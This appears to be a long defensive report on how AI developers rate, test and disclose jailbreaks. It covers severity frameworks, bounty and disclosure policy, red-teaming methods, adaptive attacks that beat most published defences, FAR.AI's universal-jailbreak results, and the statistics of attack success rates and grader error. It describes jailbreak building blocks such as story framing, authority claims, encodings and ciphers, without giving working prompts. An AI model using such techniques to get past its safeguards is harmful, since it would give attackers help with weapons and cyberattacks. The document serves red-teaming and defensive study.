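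- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
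- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, can score 0.

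The scores add up to an initial level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

The developer can raise the initial level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the output may be severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; there may be no quick repair; or the jailbreak may be much more dangerous in combination with another open finding. Adding the scores can miss these dangers because a low score on one axis pulls down the total. If developers could lower the level, a company facing bad publicity could usually find some reason to do so.

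Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very common logging software. In its first hypothetical case, a jailbroken model finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool can, so the jailbreak gives an attacker a real advantage. If the jailbreak worked only on this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, but the developer could still raise the level because of what the model had found. In the second case, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. The output is the same, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

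This moving baseline keeps a team from spending time on things attackers can already do. But it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall when a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though attackers then have more options. A developer should record the date and the comparison tools with each rating, so that people can tell later whether a lower rating reflects better safeguards or more options for attackers elsewhere.

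### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has proposed a common industry scale for rating jailbreaks. Kumari reported in *Explained* in November 2026 that the forum had released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework and was taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* adds that the forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

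The framework also covers cyber jailbreaks and has four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
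| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to guide the model | A novice can produce an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look up the technique and use it |

The framework groups the scores into severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. For example, a jailbroken model might help someone flood a website with traffic, but black-market services already sell such attacks, so the gain is zero unless the model can produce a better attack than the person could buy. A zero means that the developer can handle the problem through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings, though the forum stresses that the jailbreak can still do harm.

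Neither scale covers biology or chemistry, but a score from 0DIN, an outside bounty programme, does. It measures how much prohibited content a model produces, from 0 to 100 for each kind of harm, and combines the results into an overall score from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). The score is simpler to apply because the grader doesn't need to know what other tools can do. But a complete answer that anyone could find in a textbook might score highly, so a developer that used this score alone could prioritise the wrong reports.

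### Who should grade the failures?

These ratings depend on who assigns the scores. The rule against lowering a CJS level doesn't help if the developer has already scored the axes too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reasons to score low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They may also fear that a written record of a danger will help somebody sue them. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

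Developers can respond that they know things outsiders don't, such as what the model can do without safeguards and who has already used the jailbreak. Sending dangerous answers to more graders also makes a leak more likely. These are good reasons for the developer to make the first rating, especially when the repair is urgent, but they don't justify making that rating final. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include such decisions in its published statistics.

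Researchers also need to know what they may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it permits disclosure. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement, publish at a time coordinated with the company, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

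Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has repaired the flaw gives criminals a working method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair or after a fixed period, and notify governments and other affected developers.

They also want an independent clearing house to take reports year-round, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish repair times. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. The clearing house would need strong security, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be valuable to thieves.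 It would also need a rule for jailbreaks that remain unfixed when the agreed period ends. Extending the secrecy would remove the pressure on the developer, so it might be better to require the developer to restrict the affected function until the repair is ready.

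## Attacking the defences before launch

If testers find a flaw before launch, the developer can fix it without tightening the classifier for every customer or searching the logs for people who have already exploited the flaw. No single kind of test finds everything. Inexpensive tests miss much of what a skilled attacker would find, but skilled testers are too expensive to use on problems that a script could find overnight.

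### Five ways of attacking a system

| Method | What happens | What it finds well | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set | A program sends a fixed list of attacks | Known weaknesses, and damage done by an update | Computing time and the work of keeping the list current | New attacks, and attackers who learn from refusals |
| Automated adaptive attack | A program revises its attacks in the light of the responses | Weak points that take thousands of tries to find | Computing time, and engineers to fit the search to each defence | Ideas outside its method of search |
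| Expert red-teamers | Skilled people attack for days or weeks | Subtle weaknesses, especially where layers meet | Wages | Whatever a small team doesn't think of or have time for |
| Public bounty | The developer pays outsiders for successful attacks | A wide variety of attacks | Payments, and staff to sort the reports | Weaknesses that take inside knowledge to find |
| Government or independent evaluators | An outside team attacks, sometimes with deep access | Threats that call for specialist knowledge, and problems the developer would rather not find | Staff time, and the risk of sharing sensitive information | Harms outside the team's field |

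A developer should usually start with the cheapest tests and fix the flaws they reveal before paying for the next kind. It should add every successful attack by an expert or bounty hunter to the static set. Static sets are the easiest way to compare two versions of a system, because both face the same attacks.

The set should include conversations as well as single messages. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, compared how often attacks succeeded in a single message and over several turns. The gap was about 35 percentage points for Nova Lite and 55 points in the opposite direction for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer can't estimate one rate from the other.

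### Why a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

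The attacks all follow the same loop. A person or program proposes several attacks, scores them by how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One method used the target model's internal calculations, another trained a language model to write attacks, and a third had a language model alter the best attacks so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

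| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; sandwich prompting | Mark trusted text; repeat the user's task | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a system prompt that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit breaking | Changes the model through training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
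| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. The ready-made attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwich prompting, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Circuit breaking had reduced the success of 13 existing jailbreaks by more than 70% on average in the review by Xu and colleagues, but an adaptive attacker got through it every time.

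A static set contains attacks written for another target, often an older model. Developers know these attacks and may have used similar ones to design or train the defence, so a good score may only mean that the defence recognises familiar examples. Attackers also don't choose at random from the set. If a classifier blocks 990 of 1,000 stored attacks, its failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who works out what the other ten have in common can exploit it every time.

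Defences can still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, whatever the effort. Someone attacking a hosted product rarely has that much freedom. Defences can also perform well under adaptive attack, as Anthropic's probe-based classifiers did in a long test. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

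On a selected subset of the defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical expert would beat the program. It is still a good reason to pay for human testers after automated attacks stop finding weaknesses.

### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

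A large enough set of static attacks can still separate strong safeguards from weak ones. For the study behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document, and 21 add something that makes the model more likely to comply, such as a claim of authority. Another 17 change the form of the text, for instance by translating or encoding it, and six are follow-up messages. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and the researchers rewrote them because developers tend to block well-known wordings.

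The building blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built 500 more from the blocks that tend to work. Both collections were spread about evenly over the 23 ways of carrying a request, so that no single effective one could dominate the results.

The researchers paired the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. When the researchers sent all 360 requests ten times each without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

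Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken about 2.2 million conversations. Timm and colleagues used a three-stage funnel instead, and judged each combination of attack, model and domain separately.

| Stage | Harmful requests per domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, or 75%, to count as a universal jailbreak |

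The small first stage saves most of the money and rejects few effective attacks. If each request is an independent trial, an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing stage 1. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 19% chance of passing, but stage 2 removes nearly all of these weaker attacks. A developer can use the same design to test thousands of attacks on its own product.

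Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The red-teamer's attacks produced several times as many on Grok and Gemini, and none on the other two. They did best in the same domains as the random attacks, so a developer could use random search to find the domains where its model's defences are weakest, then have its experts focus on those.

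Biology was the exception for the two weaker models, as random search found no universal jailbreak for either. Their developers' systems also blocked more than 80% of undisguised biology requests before the model produced anything, but no cyber requests, so filters outside the model may explain the difference. Filters can't fully explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted the chemical and nuclear attacks even though OpenAI's system blocked few of those requests in advance.

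A new version can also fix one domain without improving the others. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used this work to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably obtains usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) calls the standard a floor and says developers have little excuse for failing it, because a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search.

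Timm and colleagues also make five recommendations:

- Monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer before the user receives it.
- Monitor the model's internal activity, for example with linear probes.
- Put independent filters on inputs and outputs, and have them take account of earlier messages and common encodings.
- Strengthen the instruction hierarchy, so that users can't switch off safety rules.
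- Test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

The last recommendation is easy to neglect, because a system may resist two techniques separately and fail when somebody combines them.

Timm and colleagues limited the standard to static attacks because running adaptive ones against so many combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence about attackers who use common techniques but weak evidence about experts.

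Failing to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists. Timm and colleagues also found none for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reported that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, so Timm and colleagues may have tested a stronger version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

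### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than in ordinary use. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call the difference the resilience gap:

*resilience gap* = *safe rate without attacks* − *safe rate under attack*

Researchers sent 1,200 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard to 39 text systems. They then rewrote every prompt using each attack tactic in a fixed set and sent the rewritten versions. The average safe rate, which is the share of responses that contain nothing hazardous, fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. In a smaller test of five systems that also accept images, the rate fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

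In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, all 39 text systems, which were open-weight models, scored lower under attack. On a five-level scale, 35 dropped to a lower grade, 29 by one grade and six by two. MLCommons didn't name the systems because this was a draft version of the benchmark, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a product.

Goel and colleagues suggest that, before release, organisations set a maximum gap for each hazard between the safe rate without an attack and the safe rate under attack. A developer that uses this measure should also set a minimum safe rate under attack, because the gap can be small when systems often fail even without an attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, at 6.41 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, at 52.87%. Its safe rate without an attack was only 59.28%.

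The result also depends heavily on the choice of tactics, because the benchmark gives each one equal weight. If a developer tests ten tactics, and one always works while the other nine never do, the safe rate under attack is 90%, even though an attacker needs only the one that works. Adding ten more useless tactics would raise the rate to 95% without making the system any safer. Goel and colleagues give a similar reason for warning that the benchmark isn't an assessment of risk. It is better suited to tracking one system over time with the same tactics, although their automated grader made enough mistakes that small changes in the rate may not reflect real changes in the system.

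### Government testers with deep access

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much more intensive testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, UK AISI, attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after launch.

Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to one defence after another. They also received descriptions of the safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities, the detailed content rules and the classifiers' scores. At critical times they were in contact with Anthropic's staff every day.

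The testers found prompt injections that got past early classifiers, and disguised harmful requests with ciphers and other substitutions. They also found universal jailbreaks that hid harmful material inside harmless text. Anthropic patched the prompt injections. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards instead, because blocking that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. Automated search has also found universal jailbreaks that work against deployed safeguards.

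Deep access mainly helps the developer learn why an attack worked. A bounty hunter who sees only refusals and answers may know that a method works without knowing which layer failed. Anthropic therefore uses both bounties and specialist teams. In its experience, bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find complicated weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. Anthropic's own account of the partnership gives no hours or success rates, so other developers can't use it to estimate how much of this testing they need.

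UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but its experts now need longer to find them for some models and kinds of request. UKTN (2025) reported that the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is progress, but a defence that takes several hours to break wouldn't stop the attackers in the invented chatbot's specification, who have eight weeks.

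### Choices that change the result

#### What the testers know

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. At the highest, attackers know everything about the model, including its weights. At the middle level, they can send inputs and see the scores the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest, they see only the final output, as an ordinary customer would.

Testers have a few weeks to attack a system, whereas criminals can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Giving testers inside information, such as a classifier's scores, partly makes up for the difference, even though criminals won't have those scores. Criminals may also learn the design through leaks or from former employees. In the tests of MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without full knowledge of the design and 95% with it, so keeping the design secret would have protected very little.

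Ideally, two groups of testers attack the system, one with inside information and one without. If only the informed group succeeds, the defences depend partly on secrecy, and the developer can fix them before the information leaks.

#### How many attempts they get

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a rate of about 50% for prompt injection when the attacker has ten attempts, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives the same figure.

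A developer can't reliably estimate such a figure from single attempts. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some targets remained much harder than others however often the attackers tried. A developer should therefore test with as many attempts as its requirement allows the attacker, and report the results after one, ten and 100 attempts.

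The test plan also needs to define what counts as an attempt. It could be one message, one conversation or one finished attack that took a week to prepare. For the hypothetical email assistant, an attempt is a message sent to the victim. Practising on a copy of the product doesn't count, because the victim's employer would never see it.

#### Whether layers are tested together

Readiness depends on how the complete system performs, but testers also need to attack each layer separately. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 of FAR.AI's undisguised requests before Claude Fable 5 produced anything, so that part of the test gave no information about how the model would have responded. The model's own refusals would matter if the filter later failed or a business customer were exempt from it.

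Testers can switch off one layer at a time and repeat the same attacks. If switching off the output classifier makes no difference, either the classifier isn't working or the other layers catch everything it catches. The developer should check that the classifier is connected, since a small programming error can disable a good one.

Testers whose accounts keep getting suspended will spend their time opening new ones, so the developer should exempt them from bans for most of the campaign. It should then run a shorter test with bans switched on to measure how much they slow an attacker.

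#### Whether the tested version is the one that ships

After UK AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Outsiders therefore had no evidence that the changes were enough. A developer can avoid this by reserving a few days of the outside testers' time for the final version and confirming beforehand that they can access it.

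Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more before answering, and they ran most models at or near the highest reasoning setting. A customer who chooses a faster setting may be using a system that is easier to jailbreak. A developer without time to test every setting should test the least resistant one it plans to sell.

They also tested ordinary chat through the developers' APIs, without tools or long tasks, so a company that builds an agent on one of these models can't assume the result applies to its product. Such a company needs tests that include multi-step agent tasks. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked in tasks of that kind as well as in chat.

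### Test plans for the two invented products

The plans below follow the specifications for the chatbot and the email assistant. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Public chatbot | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Freeze the planned release, with web search on. Make an unprotected copy so that graders know what a full answer contains. | Set up an imaginary company with 50 mailboxes, realistic mail and fake contracts. Give testers a copy to practise on. |
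| Week 1: static tests | Run 2,000 stored attacks through a three-stage funnel. Measure how many harmless requests the safeguards block. | Plant 300 stored attacks in messages and attachments. Measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes. |
| Weeks 2 and 3: automated adaptive attacks | Run the search with the classifier's scores, then without them. Switch off one layer at a time. | Revise the hidden text automatically, first with wide permissions and then with the planned ones. |
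| Weeks 4 to 8: expert testers | Five people work 40 hours a week, or 1,000 hours in all. Two of them know the design. | Testers prepare 500 attacks, 20 for each combination of five goals and five ways into the mailbox. |
| Week 9: outside evaluators | Specialists in biological weapons attack the final version. | A security firm that didn't work on the product attacks the final version. |

Tests in the first three weeks cover the same subjects as the chatbot's 40 confidential questions but use different questions. If the developer tuned the classifier on the confidential questions, the expert test would measure how well the classifier had memorised them.

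The assistant's testers spread their attacks across different goals and routes because they would learn little more from 500 variations of one idea than from a single test. The goals might include stealing a contract, sending a message in the user's name and deleting records. The routes might include an email, an attachment and a calendar invitation.

Repairs complicate both plans. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak of the chatbot after 600 hours, and the developer retrains the classifier. The count then has to start again, because the requirement is 1,000 hours of attacks on the new classifier. If the testers work the remaining 400 hours without finding another jailbreak, the chatbot still hasn't met its requirement, since the new classifier has had only 400 hours of testing.

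Each full round costs $150,000 at $150 an hour. Leaving the flaw in place until the round ends is a better way to save money than repairing it immediately and carrying on counting the hours. The chatbot isn't public yet, so nobody outside can exploit the flaw. The testers can spend the remaining 400 hours looking for other weaknesses, and the developer can repair them all at once before paying for a second round. The assistant's testers will need 500 new attacks for their second round, because the old ones become a static set once the developer has repaired the product against them.

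## Working out what the test results show

Suppose none of the 500 new attacks in the email assistant's second round causes an unwanted action. The true success rate could still be above zero, because even if one in 300 attacks would work, all 500 might fail by luck.

### No successes in many attempts

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as an upper limit the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

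(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If no attacks succeed in 500 attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be up to about 0.6%, and if none succeed in 1,000, it could be up to 0.3%. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the true rate there could be up to about 2.3%.

The limit is higher when some attacks succeed. The assistant's specification accepts up to five successes in 500, an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.1%. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1% could accept no more than one success in 500.

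These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. A new technique could work every time without contradicting the result. The limits also assume that the attacks are independent, but they may not be, because the assistant's testers prepare 20 for each of 25 combinations of goal and route. If all 20 attacks in a combination always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 25 independent attempts, and a test with no successful attacks would be consistent with a success rate of up to 11%. The real limit is between 0.6% and 11%, depending on how varied the attacks are.

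### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 1% of the time fails 99% of the time. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the corresponding figures for other numbers of attempts, which are about 60% after 90 and 98% after 400.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others. Differences between targets lower the average chance of a break-in over repeated attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time against half of a company's mailboxes and never against the other half. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each mailbox, attackers will have broken into only about 43% of them. If attacks always succeed against one mailbox in 100 and never against the rest, the share broken into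 stays at 1% however many attempts attackers make.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this effect in language models. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average success rate over many requests usually rises more slowly, because some requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

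If attackers don't learn from earlier attempts, an average success rate of 1% per attempt gives them at most a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The simple formula therefore gives a cautious estimate for a program that sends prepared attacks, but its estimate may be too low for a person who studies the responses.

### Two layers that each miss one attack in ten

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. If the second layer misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, the system misses 6%, even though each layer misses 10% when tested alone.

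The developer therefore needs to know how often the second layer stops attacks that have already passed the first. Timm and colleagues warn that disguised wording can often get past filters that read text, so two text filters may well miss the same attacks.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates also makes it easy to claim a very low overall rate on little evidence. A developer whose two layers each missed ten attacks in 1,000 could multiply 1% by 1% and report a combined miss rate of 0.01%. To support that figure directly, the developer would have to test the whole system with about 30,000 attacks and see none succeed.

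### When the grader makes mistakes

Large tests need automated graders, which make mistakes. In the FAR.AI study, a response counted as a success only if it passed automated checks for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Timm and colleagues compared this grader with human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 failed attacks as successful (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 successful ones (23.6%).

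The observed success rate therefore combines the successes that the grader catches with the failures that it wrongly flags:

*observed* = *true* × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − *true*) × 0.023

Rearranging this gives the correction:

*true* = (*observed* − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236)

An observed rate of 10% becomes 0.077/0.741, or about 10.4%. The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Among 1,000 responses with 104 real successes, the grader would miss about 25 successes and wrongly count about 21 failures as successes. At higher rates the misses outnumber the false alarms, and an observed 40% becomes about 51%. Below about 9%, the false alarms outnumber the misses, so the observed rate is too high.

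*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate. If the 10% came from 1,000 responses, the method gives a range of roughly 7% to 14%. Testing more responses can't reduce the uncertainty below about two percentage points on either side, because the grader's error rates are estimated from only 600 labels. To narrow the range further, the developer needs people to label more responses, and at low success rates, labels on failed attacks help most.

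The misses also affect FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, which had to succeed on at least 75% of requests according to the grader. With a miss rate of 23.6%, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. In biology the grader missed 20 of 60 successes, so an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. This may be one reason random search found no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks can still reach 75% in biology, as some of the red-teamer's did on Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted.

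#### Why the correction fails near zero

An observed rate of 1% gives a corrected rate of −1.8%, which is impossible. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 4.4%, so an observed rate of 4% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to almost 4%.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts too. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, a tester who attacks an unbreakable system 100 times has about a 90% chance of at least one apparent success. When apparent successes are rare, people can check every flagged response to rule out false alarms.

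Checking flagged responses doesn't find the successful attacks that the grader missed. If the grader flags none of 1,000 responses, the 0.3% limit applies only to successes it can catch. The limit on the true rate is about 0.4% if the grader catches 76.4% of successes, and 1.5% if it catches only 20%. If nobody knows what share it catches, the results can't set a limit on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, reaches the same conclusion about a grader that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns.

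This is a practical problem for the strongest models. Of FAR.AI's 600 responses, 200 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of those 200 was a successful attack under the final labels, so the grader's miss rate on those models is unknown. The first round of human labelling had found five successful attacks on GPT-5.5, all of which the grader had missed. Reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts reclassified all five as failed attacks. However, they re-examined only the cases where the grader and the first human label disagreed, which can lower the grader's measured error rates but can't raise them.

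#### Samples balanced by the grader's verdict

The choice of which responses to label can also distort the error rates, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in the people without biopsies, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans, so the scan caught only about 57%.

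FAR.AI's sample has a similar feature. The other 400 responses came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers balanced them between those the grader had flagged and those it hadn't. The labels imply that 188 of the 194 flagged responses and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones were real successes.

Suppose a new test produces 10,000 responses, and the grader flags 1,000. If the same proportions held, about 970 of the flagged responses and 2,530 of the others would be real successes. The true success rate would be 35% instead of 10.4%, and the grader would be missing 72% of successes instead of 23.6%. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because a test with few flagged responses is likely to contain weaker attacks, so fewer of its unflagged responses would be successes. Even so, the correction can depend heavily on where the labels came from.

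A developer can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample from the test itself, or by weighting a balanced sample to match the proportions in the test. Either way, people need to label many unflagged responses. In the cancer example, the scan's estimated catch rate is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two missed cancers, but 87% if they find one.

#### Using one grader for several models

A grader can also be better at judging one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one set of error rates to both models can produce a confident but wrong ranking. A developer comparing its new model with the old one should therefore label some responses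 from each.

### The cost of finding nothing

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200, although they never found one. They multiply the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate attack, and by the number of candidates an attacker must test before one succeeds. They also adjust for successful attacks that are near copies of each other.

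If no candidate succeeds, the estimated number an attacker would need to try is infinite, so the same rule applies as for a clean test. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, the true proportion could still be about three in 1,000, in which case an attacker would need to try about 333 on average. A full test of one candidate takes 103 attempts, enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. Testing 333 candidates would therefore take about 34,000 attempts and cost $14,200, at about 41 cents per attempt.

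This is a lower limit on the average cost. A lucky attacker could pay much less, because if three in every 1,000 candidates are universal jailbreaks, there is a 26% chance of finding at least one in the first 100.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and picks static attacks at random from the same pool. It includes the price of queries but not wages or the trouble of replacing banned accounts. Finding a jailbreak might cost less for an attacker with a better method and far more for one without the tools.

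Attackers can save money by trying each candidate on eight requests before running the full test. At 41 cents an attempt, screening 333 candidates this way would cost about $1,100. Yet the paper gives the same $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens first. It also uses that figure for every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though the models' prices differ. The figure therefore looks like the same upper limit on what the study could measure in each case, and a buyer shouldn't treat it as the price of breaking a particular model.

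The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied how strict the full test was, the number of attempts per candidate ranged from 21 to 441, and costs changed roughly in proportion. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained the most expensive to break and Grok 4.5 the cheapest.

### Hours without a jailbreak

The same method works for red-teaming hours if testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If testers spend 1,000 hours and find none, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's probe-based classifiers without a complete success, which implies that people with the same skills and access would need an average of at least 579 hours to achieve one.

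The invented chatbot has to withstand 1,000 hours of testing, but it could pass and still be jailbroken by the first group that attacks it. Such a group would be three people, each working 40 hours a week for eight weeks, or 960 hours in total. If they were as skilled as the testers and found a jailbreak every 333 hours on average, they would have a 94% chance of finding at least one.

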